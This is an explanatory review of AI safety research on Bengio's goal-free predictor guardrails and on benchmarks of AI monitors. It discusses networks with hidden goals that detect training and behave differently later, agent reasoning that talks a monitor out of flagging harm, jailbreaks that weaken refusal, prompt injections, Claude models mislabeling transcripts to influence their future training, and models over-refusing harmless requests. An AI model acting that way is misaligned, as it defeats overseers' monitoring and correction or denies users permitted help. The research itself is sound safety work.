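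Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, the predictor fails if it reports a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. But "rarely" refers to the usual mix of queries, and a burglar who tries hundreds of phrasings is searching for unusual ones that make the predictor fail.

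### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding, penalizing, ranking or selecting a predictor based on what happens, or what someone expects or wants to happen, when people use its answers. For example, if engineers save five versions of the network during training, they may keep the one that best fits a fixed dataset, but they may not release all five and then keep the one whose release was followed by the fewest burglaries.

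This rule applies even though fewer burglaries is a good result. The winning version might have prevented burglaries by exaggerating the risk and frightening people into staying home, so selecting it would favor steering people over informing them.

The rule still allows training on questions about the future. The predictor may lose points when its probability of a burglary differs from the posterior, but not for making a burglary happen. Developers may also train a new version on a dataset that adds later events. Making those events easier to predict would not improve an earlier version's training score, because that version was trained on data that were already fixed.

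A company would find it hard to follow the rule completely, because ignoring how its products perform is much harder than removing a reward from the training code. If it tried ten designs over several years and kept investing in the one whose customers were happiest, it would still be selecting for consequences, only more slowly.

The formal version of the rule generalizes the earlier example of a number that moves up or down. If we swap future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, such as burglaries at two houses that are alike in every relevant way, training must treat the predictor the same way as before. A training score that favored protecting one of the houses would fail this test. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior passes, but a half-trained network can fail just by making lopsided errors. They also say it is hard to tell from a system's behavior whether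 its training met the requirement.

### Predicting the effects of its own answers

Bengio and colleagues also want to stop the predictor from causing what it predicts, as the oracle did when its published 95% attracted thieves. They separate the probability the predictor calculates from the one the system publishes. The predictor treats the published number as another event in the world, like an alarm going off. It can then estimate, for example, how likely a burglary is if the system publishes 95%.

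In the house example, the right answer is 95% if the system publishes 95%, and 20% if it publishes 20%. Training can reward the predictor for getting both answers right without rewarding it for either outcome. When training uses predictions about published answers, engineers also block the learning signal from passing back through the published number, so the network can't reduce its loss by learning to publish whatever makes the future easier to predict.

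The question is about an intervention, in which we set the published number ourselves. Thieves may respond to that number, but it isn't evidence about the lock. If we had merely learned that the system published 95%, we might conclude that it had evidence of a broken lock. To teach the predictor this difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a published prediction affects the outcome, and adding the outcomes to the training data.

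Something still has to choose which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, which must follow written criteria that people can inspect. The scaffold could select the number that leads to less harm, which is 20%. It would then be choosing based on consequences, but anyone who audits it can see that.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

If the predictor matched the posterior exactly, and the guardrail worked well enough when supplied with exact posteriors, the whole system would be safe by the researchers' definition. But real training stops before that point, and the network could be dangerous at some stage along the way. The paper's central theorem limits the probability of this:

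P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with its guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount compared with never answering.

All the networks that the random starting settings could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their loss. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, and *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. Training also moves networks between bands, but the bound still holds because *R*_shell is already the fraction for the worst band.

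Some invented values show how the bound behaves.

| *R*_shell | *C*_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 10, which says nothing |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1, which says nothing |

No probability can be greater than 1, so the bound is useless once the product reaches 1.

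Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so tiny only because it treats the errors as independent. If one network in 100 tends to trust polite messages, and all 10,000 messages are polite, then one network in 100 could be wrong about every message. A hidden goal would also be a common cause of many errors, so the argument needs a reason to think such causes are rare.

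An appendix gives a more detailed bound for each band. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp(*K* + *M* + log *N* − *S*).

*K* measures how strongly anything that influences training, such as the slope of the loss, happens to indicate which networks are dangerous. *M* measures how far the starting settings favor dangerous networks. *N* is the number of harmful patterns of error, and *S* measures how rare each pattern is. If *K* is 7, *M* is 2, log *N* is 5 and *S* is 35, the bound is e⁻²¹, or less than one in a billion. Lowering *S* to 14 raises the bound to 1.

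Bengio and colleagues expect *S* to be enormous because it grows with the number of possible queries, while the other terms should depend mainly on how complicated the harm is. However, they acknowledge that *S* could fall sharply if harmful errors barely affect the loss. This could realistically happen with rare crimes, because a network could underestimate the probability of every burglary and still do well on nearly all its training queries. The design therefore requires that safety questions carry substantial weight in training.

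The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training has no signal pointing toward dangerous networks. This is plausible, but assuming a small *C*_bad is close to assuming the conclusion. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and half of all training runs produced dangerous predictors, *C*_bad would have to be at least 500 million. Someone who expects training to produce hidden goals will therefore reject a small *C*_bad. The proof takes only a few lines and is mainly useful for identifying what needs evidence.

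That evidence will be hard to get. Researchers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues point out that finding none wouldn't confirm it. Randomly chosen settings almost never give a network with low loss, so researchers can't simply sample good predictors and count the dangerous ones.

The argument also concerns harms that a single error is unlikely to cause, such as an AI system escaping human control, whereas our burglar might need only one mistaken answer.

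### Could goals get in anyway?

Even if training never rewards a goal, a network might develop an inner optimizer, a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal although nobody programmed it to. Suppose a network developed the goal of getting more computing power, and predicted accurately so that developers would keep it. Throughout training, it could look exactly like a predictor without that goal. Once in use, it could understate the harm of answers that helped it get more computing power.

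Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with zero loss gives the posterior's answer to every query, so it cannot do this. A network with some loss could, but only if its errors formed one of the rare harmful patterns, which training wouldn't reward. Keeping no memory between queries would also make a long scheme harder, although identical copies of a network might follow the same scheme without communicating.

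This is a good reply to the idea that training would *reward* a hidden goal. It is weaker if the goal comes with something else that training rewards, such as an efficient way of searching for explanations. Training also tests only a sample of possible queries. A network that could detect when it was being trained could answer those correctly and behave differently later.

Some research from LawZero itself suggests that this is plausible. Researchers altered the internal activity of existing language models while they read one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which switches off parts of a network and is sometimes used in training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such cues to recognize that it is in training, but the experiments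 don't show that any model uses them to hide a goal.

A related worry is that the predictor's reports might leave out information it has learned. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Explainer's stated reasons are meant to help, because training penalizes the predictor for assigning them inconsistent probabilities. For example, if the predictor gives a 50% chance that the user is planning a burglary, and a 20% chance that a user with such a plan will carry it out, then it must put the chance of a burglary at 10% or more, and an answer of 2% would be penalized.

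This makes it harder to give a false explanation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may still withhold knowledge, but argues that we can trust it when it is highly confident. If the predictor withholds knowledge by reporting high uncertainty, a cautious guardrail will block the request, which mostly hurts honest users. It would be much worse if the predictor confidently reported a 1% probability of harm while the network internally represented the burglary. Bengio and colleagues would count that as a departure from the posterior, and so an error that training penalizes. But nobody can calculate the true posterior for a real user, so training has to detect the error indirectly.

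A predictor can model an ordinary burglar without acquiring his goals. A harder case is the theory that a malicious actor secretly controls some of the data. If this theory explained the data well, it would have a lot of weight in the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people could discover this by asking the predictor to explain the data. They add that a predictor whose theory included a malicious actor would also predict harm from that actor, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This works if the theory is right about the harm. But a theory could fit every past record and still wrongly predict that the next answer is harmless, which would lower the weighted average. An earlier proposal by Bengio and several of the same colleagues would be less vulnerable because it relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of the average.

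### Listening to the most cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, published in 2025 by a conference on uncertainty in AI), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues assume that a system can already calculate posterior probabilities. They ask how to use these probabilities to block an agent's harmful actions when one of several theories of the world is true but we don't know which. Averaging the theories' forecasts could hide a high forecast from the true theory, but the highest forecast of harm is never lower than the true theory's.

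Deferring to every pessimistic theory would mean refusing almost everything, so more plausible theories get more influence. Suppose the committee has three theories about how much an answer about alarms would help the user.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a burglary if the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| It hardly helps | 70% | 1% |
| It helps a little | 25% | 4% |
| It helps a great deal | 5% | 60% |

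The weighted average is 4.7%, so a guardrail that refuses above 10% would allow the answer. One of the cautious rules multiplies each theory's weight by its forecast, then uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.7%, 1% and 3%, and the theory with the 3% product forecasts 60%, so under this rule the guardrail refuses.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this rule's estimate is never below the true probability of harm. They don't give a general figure for how much data is enough. The proof assumes that the true theory starts with some weight and that each observation is an independent sample from an unchanging source. Burglars who learn from one another's failures violate the second assumption because their behavior changes over time.

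Another rule works even if the observations depend on one another. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest forecast among the theories it kept. With α at 10%, it drops the third theory, because that theory has only 5% of the total weight. The highest remaining forecast is 4%, so the rule allows the answer. With α at 4%, it keeps the third theory and refuses.

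For this rule, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability at every point in time, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (the true theory's starting weight).

This guarantee is strong, but it can require extreme caution. If we start with 1,024 equally weighted theories and want 95% confidence, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000, so the rule has to take into account theories that are almost certainly false.

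An experiment with 1,024 candidate theories showed that this caution can reduce reward. In each round of a simulated game, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward, but the game "exploded" if the reward was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were common. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

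Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk of explosion. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be about 93%.

The system can also learn to predict records of harm instead of harm itself. One theory might predict when burglaries happen, and another might predict when somebody records a burglary. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. But if a burglar replaces the silver with convincing fakes and nobody notices, no burglary is recorded, and the second theory fits the data better. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the records as a harm itself, so that the guardrail would block the first instance of it.

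The main criticism is that this work assumes the oracle already exists, when obtaining it is the hardest part and might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A co-author anticipated this objection in a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) and agreed with it, describing the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

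There is also no independent way to confirm that the true theory was among the candidates. If it wasn't, the system may settle on the closest available theory, which might still underestimate burglaries. Bengio warns in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that an agent might also learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. A user with a hidden plan could do the same by rewording a request until the estimate falls below the threshold.

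### What the argument leaves out

The 2026 argument is meant to explain how training could produce something like the oracle, but it covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals of its own. It leaves out deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, harm from a single honest mistake, interactions between several predictors, priors or datasets designed to cause harm, and the question of which events count as harmful.

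Misuse is the exclusion that matters most for hidden plans. The guardrail is meant to help prevent misuse, and LawZero gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction. The example describes how the system should behave, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would behave this way when someone is trying to fool it.

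The theorem also doesn't show that a larger system built around the predictor would be safe. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. This is a serious concern because LawZero wants to use the predictor with agents. Bengio told interviewer Rob Wiblin that, in the short term, a predictor without goals could improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail companies could attach to existing models.

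In its announcements since July 2026, LawZero hasn't reported training a predictor of this kind or testing one. Its list of publications doesn't include any such work either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the July paper. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

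Bengio and colleagues intend the predictor to learn from contextualized data from the start, rather than start as an ordinary language model. They say that retraining an existing model with their method could still give useful evidence. They also propose tests with pairs of statements that differ only in whether something is true or someone claims it is. For example, researchers could ask for the probability that an alarm waits 30 seconds, and then the probability that a locksmith would say it does. If a manufacturer had paid locksmiths to exaggerate the delay, a predictor that distinguishes facts from claims should give a low probability for the first and a high one for the second.

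## What do tests of AI monitors show?

Monitors are the closest thing to a recognizer that companies use today. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI assistants at work. Fourteen were ordinary chat models prompted to give a suspicion score, which the researchers put on a scale from 1 to 10.

These monitors could only give a score. The researchers switched off the step that would normally stop a conversation, recorded a score for every message a monitor judged, and worked out afterwards what that monitor would have flagged at each threshold.

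### What the monitors caught

Four of the configurations differ mainly in what they read and judge. A single-message monitor reads and judges only the assistant's latest message. An intent monitor reads the whole conversation so far and rates the intent behind all the tasks taken together. An action monitor reads the same history but rates only what the assistant is doing now. A quote monitor uses one call to the model to pick out revealing quotations and another to score them. The second call is given only the quotations and the user's first message.

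Monitors are usually measured by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The table shows the results for plans divided among several requests, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. In the last two columns, each monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

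| Monitor | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quote | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The single-message monitor does surprisingly well at detecting plans whose pieces are each supposed to look innocent, partly because it reads the assistant's actions rather than the user's requests. Some of those actions, such as sending a phishing email, look bad on their own. The model that wrote the assistant's side of the transcripts also knew the user's real goal and sometimes acted on it too early. A monitor can therefore reach an AUC of roughly 0.90 here without connecting information across messages. Reading the history reduces the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 10% to 4%, and this reduction is a better measure of how much the monitors gain by putting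 the pieces together.

The history helped all nine models that ran both the single-message and intent monitors, and a model with it could do as well as a much larger model without it. The next table gives AUCs for four versions of Qwen3.5, with size measured by the number of adjustable values in the network.

| Size | Single-message | Action | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.863 | 0.901 | 0.941 |
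| 4 billion | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.961 |
| 9 billion | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| 27 billion | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.963 |

The smallest model did better with the whole conversation than the largest did with one message at a time. Past 4 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the intent monitor, and a newer commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 0.968. This suggests that recognizing these plans takes little ability once a system can see the whole conversation. It may also mean that these plans are easy to recognize. When the researchers mixed unrelated harmless requests into the harmful transcripts, the AUC of Gemma's monitors changed by at most 0.012, but they hadn't chosen those requests to mislead a monitor. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary.

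A 10% limit on false alarms is also very generous. If 1 user in 10,000 is a burglar, a monitor that catches 95% of burglars and flags 10% of everyone else will flag about 1,000 honest users for each burglar it catches. Most of Gemma's main monitors could meet a 2% limit only by flagging nothing.

### Judging the user or the assistant

The intent monitor had the highest AUC on divided plans but failed on prompt injections, where the harmful instruction comes from something the assistant reads, such as an email, not from the user. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contained such an instruction, and the monitor had to tell whether the assistant obeyed it. The intent monitor scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the assistant obeyed it. The action monitor scored 0.985.

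Refusals caused similar problems. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts but changed them so that the assistant refuses at some point. On nearly every model, the intent monitor gave the refusal itself an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a message declining to help with fraud confirms that the user is attempting it. Action monitors rarely flagged the refusal, but most had already flagged between a quarter and a half of these conversations before the assistant did anything clearly harmful.

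Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. Pramod and colleagues count them as false alarms because the assistant did no harm. But our burglar still intends to break in after the assistant refuses to help him, so a monitor meant to infer the *user's* aim should remain suspicious.

The timing results are also optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold using the transcripts they were testing on. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the assistant's first harmful step and the moment the assistant carries out its overall goal. The best monitor did this in only half of the harmful transcripts. When the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, the quote monitor's score fell from 50% to 38% and the action monitor's from 43% to 21%.

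Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. The start of the harmful period is also uncertain because AI models labeled it. When two models separately labeled 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only about two thirds of the time.

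An early flag can interrupt someone who hasn't done anything wrong, so companies have reason to care about timing. But our burglar asks only preparatory questions, so to stop him, a recognizer has to infer where the preparation is leading, which this measure penalizes.

### Does written reasoning help?

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors with four kinds of prompt, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On Gemma 4, the reasoning used 49 to 80 times as much text and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered the AUC with all four prompts. If recognizing a plan required a deliberate search through possible plans, we might expect monitors to do much better when they can write out their reasoning.

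One of the prompts that used little compute asked only for a probability, and it scored 0.945 on Gemma and 0.966 on Qwen3.6. A prompt that used more compute had the monitor list up to five guesses about the user's goal and estimate how likely each was to be harmful, much as plan-recognition programs compare candidate goals. It did about as well as the ordinary intent monitor. So these monitors don't need to write out a plan to recognize one, though they might still do some planning internally.

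A monitor can also read the reasoning of the system it is watching. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI agents control of a computer and asked them to do 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Four models monitored the agents, sometimes seeing only their commands and sometimes also their written reasoning.

Across all 36 pairings of monitor and agent, the monitors detected an average of 77% of the harmful tasks with the reasoning and 65% without it. Detection rose most, from 46% to 83%, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored GPT-4o. In five pairings, detection was slightly or moderately worse with the reasoning.

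One of the tasks was to copy someone's pictures into a folder for a later unauthorized upload. The commands looked like an ordinary backup, and the monitor flagged the task only when it also saw the agent's reasoning. Tian and colleagues say the reasoning helped the monitor infer the agent's intent, but this took little inference, because the agent had written in its reasoning that the task was to transfer the images "stealthily". Monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the original instruction, so we can't tell which of the two helped, and a user with a hidden plan wouldn't provide either one.

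In another task, the agent had to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. A monitor given only the commands classified them as malicious. When it was also given the agent's reasoning, it classified the same commands as a legitimate stress test. A plausible explanation from the agent can therefore cause a monitor to miss harmful behavior it would otherwise detect.

Tian and colleagues also had monitors summarize each interaction and then judge the summaries together, which improved detection by up to 13%. But they don't report how often any of their monitors flagged harmless tasks, and a monitor that flagged every task would have detected all the harmful ones.

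### Wording or outcomes

A monitor could also get good scores by reacting to alarming words, without any idea of what would happen next. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that safety-trained models often react this way. They point out that models often refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

One test used 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either dangerous or innocent, and answering the question would be either harmful or harmless. The informative cases are those in which the background is misleading. Llama-3-8B, one of the 12 models tested, answered 18% of the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds and refused 65% of the harmless questions with dangerous ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size erred in the other direction, answering 84% of the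 former and refusing 9% of the latter.

All 12 models tested by Wu and colleagues refused harmful questions that sounded innocent more often than harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 82% of the harmful questions and 65% of the harmless ones. A model that responded only to the background would have refused none of the harmful questions and all of the harmless ones, so what the models were asked affected them more than how alarming the background was. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording and neglect consequences, which they call "consequence-blindness", but their figures seem to support a milder conclusion.

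This still doesn't show that the models forecast anything, because a model could learn to refuse certain subjects without working out what any particular user would do. A question about poisons, for example, is usually more harmful to answer than one about gardening. The dinner invitation that leaves the neighbor's house empty would be a better test, because neither its wording nor its subject is alarming.

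Teaching models to reason about consequences had mixed results. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 examples of such reasoning, after which it complied with 35% of persuasively reworded harmful requests, down from 73%. But training on the same kinds of requests without written reasoning lowered the rate to 37%, so most of the improvement probably came from the safety examples themselves. A Qwen3 model trained to reason before answering also refused 57% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the version that answered directly refused 38%.

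The test also never changes what a refusal accomplishes, so it can't show whether a model chooses its answers for their effects.

### Recognizing harm and refusing inside a model

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. The researchers studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion adjustable values. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text. After the user's request, a fixed piece of text marks the end of the user's turn, and then the model replies. The researchers compared the hidden state at the end of the request with the one at the end of this fixed text.

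When the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, it had often classified the request correctly first. At the end of the request, its hidden states in these cases were grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

To test whether these patterns affect what a model does, they calculated a "harmfulness direction":

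*v* = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests)

They calculated a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and accepted requests, using the later position. Adding either direction to the hidden states could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, the researchers showed the model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes the model refuse.

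Some tricks for getting past a model's safeguards worked by weakening its refusal signal, while the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. When the researchers trained models to comply with up to 400 harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones too, but their internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds on this separation between representing harm and refusing by trying to preserve refusals that later training might remove.

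Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a monitor. On persuasively reworded requests that had fooled Qwen2, the monitor was right 75% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. On requests hidden in elaborate templates, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 91% for Llama Guard. They warn that the monitor can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request and that larger models may work differently. They tested only single requests, so it is unclear whether a model builds up a similar signal over three questions that are each harmless.

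These results make it less likely that recognizing harm depends on a drive to refuse. They don't show whether it depends on other kinds of goals, because all three models had already been trained from text predictors into assistants.

### The missing comparison

The same problem affects every monitor in these tests. Most are chat models that developers have tuned with rewards, and even the specialized classifiers in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark were first trained to follow instructions. The tests show that a system that can only give scores can recognize many divided plans. But such a system can still have goals, as the Claude models showed when they mislabeled transcripts to influence how developers would train future models.

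A simpler monitor might seem to avoid the problem. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trains a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a model's hidden state *h* whether a request will lead to a harmful response, before the model has written anything:

probability = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

Training sets the numbers *W* and *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe learns from labeled examples under plain log likelihood, so by Bengio and colleagues' standard it has no goal. But the probe takes only *h* as input, and the language model computes *h*, so the probe is not evidence that a model without goals would have computed anything as useful.

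We need to compare models that have only learned to predict text with models that developers have also tuned with rewards, using the same hidden plans. A brief search found no study that does this. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tests models straight after they learn to predict text, and reports that attempts to get unsafe text succeeded 44% of the time with a standard model and 11% with one that had learned from safer data. But this measures what the models write, and a model may recognize a planned burglary in a message and still continue the message.

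The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could copy a pretrained model and tune the copy with rewards in the usual way. They could then train both models on the same few thousand transcripts, labeled by whether the user had a harmful plan, and compare their AUCs on new transcripts. Without this shared training, the comparison would be unfair because the pretrained model might continue the conversation instead of giving a score.

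The new transcripts would have to be harder than the existing ones. A single-message monitor should score close to 0.5 on them, so that only a system that connects the requests can do well. The transcripts should also include innocent people who ask the same questions, such as burglary victims who mention the break-in elsewhere in the conversation.

If the pretrained copy scored 0.94 and the tuned copy 0.95, it would be hard to argue that a good recognizer needs whatever goals the rewards produce. Scores of 0.75 and 0.95 would be harder to interpret, because the rewards might have given the tuned copy goals that help it recognize plans, or only taught it to keep track of long conversations. Researchers could check by tuning a third copy with rewards for something unrelated to people's aims, such as solving mathematics problems.

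Researchers would also have to check whether the pretrained copy lacks goals, since it learned from text written by people who have them. They could tell each copy that flagged users will lose their accounts, then tell it that nobody will read the flags, and see whether its scores change. If a copy recognized the plans well and gave the same scores both times, that would be good evidence that it wasn't choosing its scores for their effects on the users.
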